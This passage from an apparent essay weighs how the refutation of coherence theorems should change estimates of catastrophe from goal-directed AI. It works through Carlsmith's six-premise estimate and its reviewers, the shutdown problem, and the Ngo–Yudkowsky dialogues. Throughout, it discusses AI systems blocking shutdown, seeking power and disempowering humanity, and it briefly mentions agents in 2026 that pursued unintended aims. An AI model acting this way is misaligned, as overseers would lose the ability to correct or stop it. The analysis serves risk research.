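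The remaining term, *s*, is the chance of catastrophe if AI is goal-directed. It covers the other four premises: competence, conflict, opportunity and failure to correct.

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.4 and that the chances of success are 0.5 for coherence, 0.7 for training and 0.3 for selection. All three processes fail with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.895. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.4 × 0.895 = 0.358.

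If the chance for coherence drops to zero, at least one of the other two processes succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.316. Credence falls by only 4.2 percentage points because coherence makes a difference only if training and selection both fail, which has a 21% chance. For someone who puts the chance for training at 0.2 instead of 0.7, the chance of catastrophe falls from 0.288 to 0.176.

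If the coherence argument fails, *s* might also fall, because the argument gave some support to instrumental convergence and to the idea that AI would pursue its goals relentlessly. If *s* falls to 0.3, the chance of catastrophe drops to 0.237, mostly because of the change in *s*.

| Situation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence is one of three reasons | 0.358 | 0.316 |
| The same, and *s* falls from 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.358 | 0.237 |
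| Coherence is the only reason | 0.200 | Zero, or a background rate |
| Coherence was never a reason | 0.316 | 0.316 |

The background rate is the chance of catastrophe without goal-directed AI, for example through gradual disempowerment or misuse.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the three processes as independent, which they probably aren't. For example, all three might fail together if neural networks turned out to be bad at holding lasting goals. If coherence succeeds only in cases where training or selection would succeed anyway, losing it doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. At the other extreme, coherence succeeds whenever both of the others fail. Goal-directed AI is then certain until coherence is removed, and removing it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.4 to 0.316. With these values for training and selection, the fall could therefore be anything from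 zero to 8.4 percentage points.

Setting the chance for coherence to zero also lowers it too much. Even without the theorem, Grace's weaker claim that systems tend to correct preferences that waste their resources may still be true. If the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.333.

The formula leaves out the chance of catastrophe if AI isn't goal-directed. If that chance is 5%, the total probability of catastrophe falls from about 0.363 to 0.327 when the coherence argument fails. For someone who relied only on that argument, it falls from 0.225 to 0.05.

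A less obvious assumption is that goals are equally dangerous wherever they come from. If pressure towards coherence would make goals more relentless as well as more likely, then *s* should be higher when that pressure is strong. Someone who believed this has to lower *s* when they give up the coherence argument, but someone who thought training alone would produce relentless agents does not.

### Losing a reason and finding contrary evidence

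Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001) distinguishes two ways new information can defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the latter as a reason to doubt that the usual relationship between premises and conclusion holds in the case at hand.

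Pollock's example is an object that looks red. If you learn that it is under a red light, its appearance no longer shows that it is red. But you haven't learned that it isn't red, because red objects look red in red light too. Your credence that it is red should return to what it would have been if you hadn't looked. If you knew that half the objects in the room were red, that would be 50%.

The refutation of the coherence theorem undercuts one argument for goal-directed AI. It shows that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't make an agent an expected utility maximiser, but it doesn't show whether advanced AI will have goals. It therefore changes *r*₁ but not the chances for training and selection. A rebuttal would be evidence that AI won't be goal-directed, whatever the supposed cause. Suppose someone discovered a limit on neural networks that had a 50% chance of blocking all three processes.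 The chance of goal-directed AI would fall from 0.895 to about 0.45, and the chance of catastrophe from 0.358 to 0.179. That is more than four times the fall from losing the coherence route.

Pollock would object to the formula itself, because he doubts that separate reasons for a belief add up. Suppose Brown says that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, and then Smith says so too. It seems natural to become more confident, but we should become less confident if people in their community confirm each other's stories only when they are lying. Pollock concludes that we should reason from how reliable such joint reports are, and that otherwise a conclusion is only as well supported as the best single argument for it. Training is the strongest of the three reasons in the earlier example, so by that rule losing the coherence argument should not change our credence.

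The Fredonia case is a good reason not to assume independence, but it doesn't show that several reasons never support a conclusion better than one. Pollock's rule is also about how well arguments justify a belief, while each *r* is the chance that something will happen. A house with faulty wiring and a careless smoker is more likely to burn down than a house with only one of them. Similarly, AI that faces several pressures to develop goals is more likely to develop them than AI that faces only one, unless the pressures all succeed or fail together.

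### What to believe if an argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied a related problem in estimates of rare disasters. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

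Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

This formula gives the same answer as the model above. Suppose the 0.5 for coherence means a 50% chance that the coherence argument is sound, and that a sound argument would make goal-directed AI certain. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.4 if the argument is sound and 0.316 if it isn't, which averages to 0.358, as before. Learning that the argument is unsound lowers the chance from 0.358 to 0.316.

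Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. A pessimist might think that a coherence argument would make catastrophe 99% likely if it were sound, but allow a 10% chance that it is flawed and put the risk at 30% in that case. The pessimist's overall estimate should then be about 92%. If the argument is refuted, the estimate should fall to 30%, which is still a lot of risk.

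The chance of disaster if the argument is unsound is the hardest term to estimate, because the estimate has to rest on other arguments. Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. The analysis argued that any such black hole would quickly decay. If that was wrong, the black hole probably couldn't lose its electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already have been seen in those produced by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, either a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A flaw in the first argument would leave the other two standing. Training and selection are similar fallbacks in the case for catastrophe, except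 that both still need the premises in *s*.

### Whether the error reflects on the people who made it

The failure of the coherence argument may also be a reason to lower our credence in the other premises, which the calculation so far has left unchanged. Omohundro made his claim about a theorem in 2007, and the detailed refutation did not appear until 2023, although finding the mistake required only checking what the theorems assume, not new mathematics. If the same writers also supplied our reasons for the other premises, perhaps we should trust those reasons less.

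Suppose the writers are either careful, in which case *s* is 0.5, or careless, in which case it is 0.2. If we start out two-thirds confident that they are careful, *s* is 0.4 overall. If careless writers are twice as likely to make a mistake like this, we should now think the two possibilities equally likely, so *s* falls to 0.35 and the chance of catastrophe is about 0.277. For *s* to fall to 0.3, careless writers would have to be four times as likely to make the mistake.

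Long-lived errors may not be much more likely among careless people than among careful ones. Ord and colleagues note that biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years. An American particle accelerator ran for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report, which treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't survived. Physicists are not generally careless, and they had good reason to check that argument.

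The coherence mistake was easier to find than either of these, which counts against the people who made it. Defenders reply that anyone who puts a theorem into plain English leaves out some of its assumptions, and that Shah and others had questioned the argument's conclusion well before 2023. The delay in finding the mistake also reflects badly on people who thought the danger was exaggerated, because they could have looked up the theorems too.

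How far a person's credence should fall depends on why they accepted the other premises. A larger fall is reasonable if they trusted the writers' judgement, but the writers' record matters little if they assessed the evidence themselves. For instance, what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 is equally good evidence no matter who was wrong about decision theory in 2007.

### Arguments that change while the conclusion stays

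A second reason for suspicion is that people who gave up the coherence argument kept its conclusion and found other reasons for it. In a talk to effective altruists, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) called this "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, he said, that is a "check engine light" for motivated reasoning. He thought effective altruists were especially prone to this because AI was fun to talk about and had become part of their culture, sceptical experts rarely wrote detailed criticism, and nobody could check predictions about the distant future.

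The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a similar warning after a 2019 conference at which he counted at least six distinct arguments for working on AI safety. In a discussion under his essay, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019), he listed criticism of coherence arguments among the changes of the previous decade. He offered three possible explanations for the changes:

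- Newcomers had joined because of the old arguments, rejected them and developed new ones.
- The original advocates had changed their minds.
- The original advocates had held the other views all along, and only the emphasis had changed.

Ngo thought either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. His view of the original arguments went from roughly "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", so his confidence fell slightly.

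An early advocate replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared in the early discussions. Some people in any field change their minds, the advocate added, even if its subject is important, so only an unusual number of changes should count as evidence. Ngo answered that he had found more changes than he had thought there were, enough to lower his confidence. Both have a point. Changes of mind are evidence against the danger only if they are more likely when the danger isn't real. But someone who had thought the early arguments almost flawless should think less of them after learning that other supporters had rejected them.

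A concern can also be justified even if its supporters disagree about the reasons. Ngo credits Beth Barnes with a comparison to nuclear weapons. Before anyone had built one, people could have given at least four different arguments for worrying about them. Some of those arguments would look silly today, but the worry would still have been correct. Ngo later decided that several of his six arguments were aspects of a single argument. This makes the history of the arguments look less like drift, but it also means that they offer less independent support than he first thought.

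*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) documents a different change in the case for AI risk. The early case assumed that one system's abilities would increase suddenly, which would explain how it could overpower everyone else and why people couldn't correct it by trial and error. Some later writers dropped this assumption but kept the problem of misaligned goals. Others turned to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski complained that the newer arguments were less detailed. His essay isn't about coherence, so it doesn't show that anybody invented a new argument to replace the theorem.

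Carlsmith responded to Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo in a footnote to his 2021 report. He saw some drift in places, but said that for him and various others the basic thrust had been "pretty constant": advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and agents with problematic objectives might have incentives to disempower humans. This is a good answer to the complaint about sudden jumps, which he never thought essential. It is a less complete answer about coherence, because it starts with agents that already have objectives. The coherence argument was supposed to explain why there would be such agents, and that explanation could have changed without affecting anything in his summary.

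The dates help settle how suspicious we should be of these arguments. Carlsmith published his reasons for expecting planning systems two years before the 2023 refutation, so he didn't write them in response to it. But he did set out to answer objections raised since the early work, and he cites Shah's from 2018. The arguments therefore changed partly in response to criticism, which we would hope to see from honest inquirers but would also expect from motivated ones.

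Drift is therefore a reason to examine the new arguments more closely, but it matters less once we have done so. Thorstad uses "premise shifting" for a more specific complaint, that the case built on the power-seeking theorems concerns shutdown rather than disempowerment. Readers can check this from the paper alone, without guessing at anyone's motives. If the argument from training passes such checks, its late arrival is no reason to lower *r*₂.

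### Design options that inevitability had closed

Designers have more options if advanced AI need not maximise expected utility, and some of these could make AI easier to correct.

The main example is the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the task as designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that doesn't try to block or trigger the shutdown mechanism, and that otherwise does its job well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains why this is hard. In a 2024 paper, Thornley (EJT) modelled an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or stop anyone from pressing it. He assumed, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it plans by working backwards from later choices. Under these assumptions, the agent will stop anyone from pressing the button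 if it expects to do more good by staying on, and will press the button itself if it expects to do more good switched off.

An agent with complete preferences will leave its shutdown button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run. If designers give a factory system credit for 100 paperclips when someone shuts it down, and it would make exactly 100 if it kept running, it has no reason to touch the button. But if a faster machine lets it make 101, it has a reason to stay on, and if a fault reduces its output to 99, it has a reason to get itself shut down. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) calls this kind of balance nearly impossible to achieve.

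Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences instead. When an agent has a preferential gap between two options, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, slightly improving one need not make the agent prefer it. If the system has a wide enough gap between shutting down and continuing to run, it has no preference between them whether it would make 99 paperclips or 101. An agent with no preference might still block the shutdown button at random, so designers would also need it to follow a rule, such as leaving the button alone unless it prefers to block it.

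Barrington proposes absolute constraints, which give duties priority over any amount of value. His AI would prefer that nobody pressed the button, but would recognise a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply. Because almost every action carries a tiny risk of breaking a duty, the AI rounds its expected violations and ignores the smallest ones.

Barrington imagines Ronnie, who is aiming a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is chamber 1, firing would kill Amber but save many other people. If it is any other chamber, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, so he should hold his fire if he knows that chamber 1 is loaded. He should also hold his fire if he knows that it isn't, because he would frighten Amber and save no one. But if he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her might round down to zero, and the chance of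 saving many people would then favour firing. An agent that chose this way would violate independence, so it couldn't be an expected utility maximiser.

The example also shows that an absolute constraint is less absolute than it sounds. Barrington admits that an AI would have reason to look for loopholes in its duties, so designers would have to specify those duties precisely and succeed in training the AI to follow them. But he argues that the environment would not push such a system to become an expected value maximiser, and that supposed pressure was the reason for thinking such designs couldn't last.

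In the formula, a working design would lower *s* by making failure to correct less likely. If there were a 25% chance that such a design would work, that everyone who mattered would use it, and that it would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, *s* would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. An estimate of 25% seems optimistic for now. Thornley and Barrington describe the preferences an agent should have, but developers would still need a reliable way to train agents to have them. Competition could also favour systems without the safeguard. Only people who had thought these options closed should make this reduction, since anyone who had always considered them open should already have counted them.

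### When there is nothing to subtract

For someone who never relied on the theorem, *r*₁ was zero from the start, so in the example their estimate is 0.316 both before and after the refutation. They didn't use coherence to support instrumental convergence, so they have no reason to lower *s* on that account either. Their estimate could still fall if the mistake is evidence that writers they trusted are less reliable than they thought.

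This is the best argument for almost no change, but it is easy to claim in hindsight. A person can rely on coherence without citing a theorem, as Grace says the argument from competence does. To check whether their own estimate relies on it, a person can ask why they expect an AI to pursue its goals far enough to disempower humanity. They have a reason to lower their estimate if they answer that any capable agent must be a consistent maximiser, but not if they answer that training rewards persistence or that taking over would be easy enough for even a weakly motivated agent to try.

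The opposite mistake is to lower an estimate twice for the same criticism. Someone who settled on an estimate in 2024, after reading the criticism, has presumably allowed for it already. Someone who borrowed their estimate from an expert needs to know what the expert was relying on, and when, to tell whether the estimate already allows for the criticism.

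## Carlsmith's estimate and its reviewers

Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises and gives a probability and reasons for each. Few experts explain their estimates in enough detail for others to tell what the estimates rely on. Because Carlsmith does, we can remove the coherence argument and see which of his probabilities, if any, have to change.

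### The six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They are advanced in that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. They plan in that they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They are strategically aware in that the model can predict fairly accurately what would happen if they gained power over people.

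Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that look attractive to use anyway. | 40% | 20.8% |
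| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He needs the sixth premise because he defines "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. If permanent disempowerment is enough for catastrophe, the sixth premise is unnecessary and the probability is 5.4%.

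He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't quite fit the premises. He leaves out misuse and any catastrophe that doesn't involve AI systems seeking power, so the estimate doesn't cover most of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. He also warns against taking the number too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

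In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't give new probabilities for the premises, but greater confidence in the second, that people will build agents, could not have doubled the estimate by itself. Certainty about that premise would raise the total only to 6.4%, and certainty about the first two would raise it only to 9.9%. So he must have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises, or for scenarios that the six premises don't cover.

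### What Carlsmith means by planning

Carlsmith says he wants to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization". He bases his definition of agentic planning on ordinary human examples, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco or working out the safest way to cut down a tree. A person doing this uses their understanding of how actions lead to results to choose actions whose results score well by some standard. An AI system counts as a planner if it does something similar enough that we can predict its behaviour in the same way.

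The definition leaves a lot open. A planner need not:

- maximise expected utility, or contain an explicit formula for what it wants;
- have objectives that are simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances;
- plan in every situation it meets;
- be able to modify itself;
- be a single system.

MuZero, a program that learns to play board games and video games, qualifies as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. It isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only the game. Thermostats and robots that twitch at random don't qualify as planners.

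The last example shows that agentic planning and expected utility maximisation are different properties. Shah's twitching robot maximises some utility function but doesn't plan, while a person with preferential gaps can still plan a trip. So neither proving that advanced AI must maximise expected utility nor refuting the coherence theorem would show whether it will plan.

### Where coherence could still affect the number

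The coherence argument bears most directly on the second premise, because it was supposed to explain why advanced AI would be goal-directed. Carlsmith bases his 80% mainly on the usefulness of planning, and partly on the available techniques and on planning as a by-product of sophistication. The remaining 20% reflects the possibility that planning is less useful than it seems, or that collections of specialised systems could do the work. He doesn't mention dominated strategies or money pumps in support of the estimate.

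The by-product argument comes closest to the old claim that intelligence makes goals inevitable. In a footnote, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that optimising almost anything hard enough may produce a system that plans. Yudkowsky's evidence is an analogy with natural selection, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who plan. Whether or not the analogy is sound, it doesn't depend on a theorem about preferences.

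If a reader who accepted the 80% partly because of the coherence argument now lowers it to 70%, the product falls from 5.1% to 4.5%. To reach 1% by changing this premise alone, the reader would have to lower it to about 16%. A valid coherence theorem would not raise the product much either. If it proved that all advanced AI would plan, the second premise would rise to 100% and the product to 6.4%, unless the theorem also changed the later premises.

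Coherence could matter more to the third and fourth premises, which concern whether misaligned systems seek power. Carlsmith calls a system misaligned if problems with its objectives lead it to do things its designers didn't intend. Such a system needn't seek power. He imagines one that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. This could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't trying to stop anyone from correcting it.

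To connect the two, Carlsmith relies on a version of instrumental convergence. He says that if an APS system plans in pursuit of faulty objectives, we should expect it by default to seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations. Power would help with most objectives, and a strategically aware planner could notice this. Training might produce a planner that never considers seeking power, or one that always rejects it, but he thinks the first would take "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful according to its own model.

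His main experimental example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. Nobody rewarded either team for controlling the blocks and ramps, but both learned to do so, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could use them. The experiment shows agents with opposite aims competing for the same resources, and it doesn't rely on assuming that their preferences are consistent. But it is weak evidence about whether AIs would seize power from people, because the developers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour and it is unclear whether the players were planning at all.

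Carlsmith cites the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues, which assume an agent that maximises expected reward. He cites them in footnotes, as a formal version of a similar argument and for a more formal definition of power. His reason for thinking that a capable planner would find power useful does not depend on the theorems.

### How far the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith then worked, asked people to review a draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects their reviews, and later additions brought its main list to twelve. The reviewers include Garfinkel, Levinstein, Soares, Tarsney and Thorstad, whose work has already come up, as well as the philosopher David Wallace and two forecasters of AI progress, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

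The columns below follow the order of the six premises. The totals are each person's own estimate for 2070 and may differ from the product of the six probabilities.

| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Serious damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
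| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4–6 together | – | – | Above 77% |

Soares gave no separate number for incentives. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the total at 65%, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because he gave some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself.

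Most of the gap between the extreme estimates, Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's, comes from the third and fifth premises. The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities is about two million times Thorstad's total. Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's for the third premise and 190 times for the fifth, but only 4.5 times for the incentives premise. If Thorstad raised his probability for the incentives premise from 20% to Carlsmith's 80%, his total would still be less than one in a million.

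Leaving out Thorstad, whose numbers are unusual, doesn't make incentives much more important. Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's, and the biggest difference is again the third premise, where Lifland's probability is five times as high. For incentives, Lifland gave 90% and Garfinkel gave 80%. Garfinkel, Wallace and Tarsney all gave the same 80% as Carlsmith, yet their totals differ by a factor of almost nine. Wallace's total is low mainly because he gave only a 10% chance that such systems would be possible by 2070.

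The reviewers therefore disagreed mostly about when APS systems would arrive, how hard it would be to make them safe, and whether people could stop them. None of the main objections in Carlsmith's summary mentions coherence theorems or expected utility. The twelve invited reviewers aren't a representative sample, but several knew the literature on agency and rationality well. If they had thought the estimate depended on a disputed theorem, at least one would probably have made this a main objection.

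### Doubts about planning and power-seeking

The closest objections concern planning and instrumental convergence. Garfinkel discusses both at length in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, to which Carlsmith added replies. Garfinkel argues that planning isn't inherently more useful than learning from experience. Given enough games, a version of the Go program AlphaGo that couldn't plan could in principle play as well as the real one. But he expects developers to build planners because real-world experience is often too scarce to learn from. He disputes one of Carlsmith's reasons for the second premise but still gives the premise a probability of 80%.

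His doubts about power-seeking make much more difference. He accepts that for the vast majority of objectives an AI could have, the best course of action would involve gaining power in harmful ways, but he denies that we can infer from this how hard it is to train a system that doesn't. His example is a self-driving toy car that can leave its engine off, or turn it on and then choose among many speeds. Turning the engine on is best for almost every objective, since only one possible journey has it off. But if trainers penalise the car whenever it starts its engine, it will soon learn not to. Adding thousands more speeds makes the engine useful for even more objectives without making the training any harder.

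Garfinkel accepts a claim about what an ideal maximiser would do, the claim closest to what the coherence argument needs, and still puts the total risk at 0.4%. Repairing the theorem would therefore give him little reason to raise his estimate.

He also describes a system that is misaligned without seeking power. Its trainers penalise anything close to violence in many different situations, but they penalise walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT" in an environment with only one such door. In a new building, the system goes through other fire exits but still refuses to hurt anyone. Carlsmith agrees in his reply that training specifically against power-seeking might work, and calls this one of his main sources of optimism. He worries more that people will reward good behaviour from a system that is waiting for a chance to gain power than that they will reward openly bad behaviour. A system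 might also learn a rule too narrowly, for example by freezing a person instead of killing them.

Garfinkel gives the third premise 15% and Carlsmith gives it 40%, largely because they make different guesses about how well what an AI learns in training carries over to new situations. Neither side can settle that question by reasoning about preferences.

In his review, Thorstad asked for a clearer account of agentic planning and a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. In a later paper, he points out that the third and fourth premises both rely on instrumental convergence. The third does because it is hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help achieve, and the fourth because power helps with so many goals. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence therefore has to lower two of the six probabilities.

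Thorstad also describes how badly misaligned a system would have to be to disempower humanity. It might care far too little about what happens to people, or value something else so much that getting an achievable amount of it would outweigh humanity's loss of control. He doesn't think known training failures are nearly this severe. In one, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems gain experience of more situations.

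That is a reasonable objection to inferring catastrophe from toy examples, but it doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1% for the third premise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable than the one that collected keys, and they still pursued an aim their developers hadn't intended. They didn't show the extreme misalignment Thorstad describes, but their behavior makes it harder to be almost certain that greater capability will solve the problem.

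Thorstad comes close to a coherence objection when he notes that arguments for instrumental convergence often treat AI as optimising goals, in something like the sense of maximising expected utility. He says this may not be obvious, but chooses not to pursue the point. His own argument, that he wouldn't rob a bank because he also values other things, applies equally to an agent with perfectly coherent preferences.

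### Coherence under another name

A critic might say that Carlsmith has only changed the vocabulary. To get from planning to power-seeking, he has to predict that a system will seek power whenever it can tell that doing so would promote its objectives. That sounds like a system that always takes the option with the highest score. Carlsmith partly invites the criticism, because he says he tried to build such predictions into his definitions. He also warns that people may shift between weaker and stronger senses of planning as they reason, and says this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

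We can test the criticism with an agent that plans but has incomplete preferences. Even if it has a preferential gap between eggs and albums, it will plan to get money if money is easy to get, because money would buy more of both.

Now suppose that getting the money requires betraying a friend, and the agent has a gap between money and loyalty too. We can no longer predict what it will do. Making its preferences complete wouldn't be enough to let us predict it, because an expected utility maximiser might value loyalty far more than money, or hardly at all. We would also need to know what the agent wants, and we can't learn that from a coherence theorem.

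The criticism is stronger when the argument moves from modest power-seeking to taking over the world. Garfinkel gives the example of a couch potato, who spends most of the day playing video games, thinks about going to the gym and decides to stay in. This person makes plans and understands what power is, but shows little interest in getting it. Carlsmith answers that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. A superintelligent one might be able to gain much larger kinds of power with equally little effort.

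That answer doesn't depend on coherence, because the couch potato's desires stay the same and only become easier to satisfy. But Carlsmith adds that with a superintelligent couch potato, we have to consider what happens when "extreme levels of optimization power" act on its objectives. This could mean only that the system is better at getting what it wants, or it could mean that the system wants more or pursues what it wants more relentlessly. Pressure towards coherence was once supposed to explain the second possibility, and Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't imply it. He concedes that people who are very good at science or engineering can resemble couch potatoes in many respects.

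A planner might also become more consistent because consistency would help it reach its goals. A summary posted under *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* lists as an open question whether agents with many different goals have reason to seek rationality. If they do, planning in the weak sense could gradually turn into something closer to maximising. Omohundro made the same prediction about self-improving machines, and the same limits apply here. Carlsmith doesn't need the prediction, because his definition doesn't require a planner to be able to modify itself.

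So the charge fails against the second premise, because developers can have strong reasons to build planners that aren't maximisers. It partly succeeds against anyone whose reason for accepting the later premises is that they imagine a planner pursuing its objectives without limit. In 2024 Carlsmith admitted that his report had paid too little attention to the trade-offs an AI would face in deciding whether to seek power. Someone who had overlooked those trade-offs might lower the third premise from 40% to 30%, which would reduce the total to 3.9%. Lowering the incentives premise to 70% as well would reduce it to 3.4%. Using Garfinkel's 15% for the third premise and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers would give a total of 1.9%.

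## Estimates by writers who use coherence arguments

Removing the coherence argument barely changes Carlsmith's estimate. The estimates most likely to depend on it come from writers at or associated with MIRI, who often cite coherence theorems and think catastrophe much more likely than he does. Soares has put the chance of ruin above 90%. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for the chance that a "miracle", meaning a favourable surprise that Yudkowsky's model of AI doesn't predict, would save humanity. Yudkowsky would say only that it was below 10%.

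### Coherence in the dialogues with Ngo

Ngo and Yudkowsky held these conversations in writing, with Soares moderating. In the first, they disagreed about whether an AI could understand the world much better than people do and yet be much less inclined to act on it. Ngo thought it could. He argued that an AI trained to prove theorems might far surpass mathematicians without having any goals in the real world, and that one trained on experiments lasting a few hours might lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a week. He thought people could use such systems for alignment research before anybody built a more dangerous one.

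Yudkowsky replied that skills that look separate often have a lot in common. If a system learns to drive red cars, it will be able to drive blue ones too, whether or not its makers wanted that. Similarly, he expected a system that could solve hard scientific problems to have most of what it would need to outwit people. He conceded that theorem-proving might be an exception, but he knew of no way to save the world with theorems alone.

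He thinks the skills all involve a search for actions that lead to high-scoring outcomes. He calls this consequentialism and sees it even in a cat. No single part of the cat's brain needs to contain a plan for catching a mouse, but each time a mouse gets away, many parts of the brain change slightly, and over time the changes all push towards catching mice.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far the danger depended on an AI reasoning explicitly about utility functions. Yudkowsky said that such reasoning might come later, and that a system first has to stop working against itself, for example by no longer making money-pump trades that turn five apples into four. In his view, training that discourages this waste makes the system's parts work together, which produces an imperfect "shadow" of an ideal structure he calls Utility. He described the coherence theorems as "a dozen mathematical spotlights" pointing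 at that structure.

Yudkowsky's argument differs from the four-step inference that EJT attacked. He treated the agreement among several theorems as evidence that all effective planning has one underlying structure. He compared people who object that real systems don't meet a theorem's conditions to an inventor who thinks thermodynamics doesn't apply to his engine because it isn't the ideal engine in the textbook.

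The comparison with thermodynamics is overstated. Every engine falls short of the ideal one and wastes energy as a result, but EJT's agent with preferential gaps can fall short of Yudkowsky's ideal without wasting anything. The theorems are also less independent than they sound. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem all assume completeness, so they would all lead to utility functions even if many effective planners had preferential gaps.

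Yudkowsky later suggested that sceptics practise working out, a few dozen times, how to pump money from agents whose choices seem to violate expected utility. The exercise fails for EJT's agent, provided the agent knows which trades are coming.

### Danger in the search itself

Yudkowsky's explanation of the danger doesn't rely on the theorems. He asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or preferences, but if killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, it will output the actions that kill them. He concluded that the danger comes from any sufficiently strong search for outcomes, however a system carries it out.

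Ngo proposed a planner that only writes down plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that anyone could make it dangerous by giving it the real situation as its hypothetical. Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system able to design nanotechnology.

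The time machine illustrates why a strong search can be dangerous without malice. But it considers every possible action and always finds the best one, so it doesn't show how widely a trained system will search. Yudkowsky needs the claim about a common underlying structure to apply the example to trained systems. When Ngo asked how a planner could avoid being consequentialist, Yudkowsky said that a system with no preference between outcomes would lie on the ground twitching. Shah's robot does exactly that, and it still maximises a utility function. So we should expect something more dangerous than the robot because people will want AI to do difficult things, which is the argument from competence and training.

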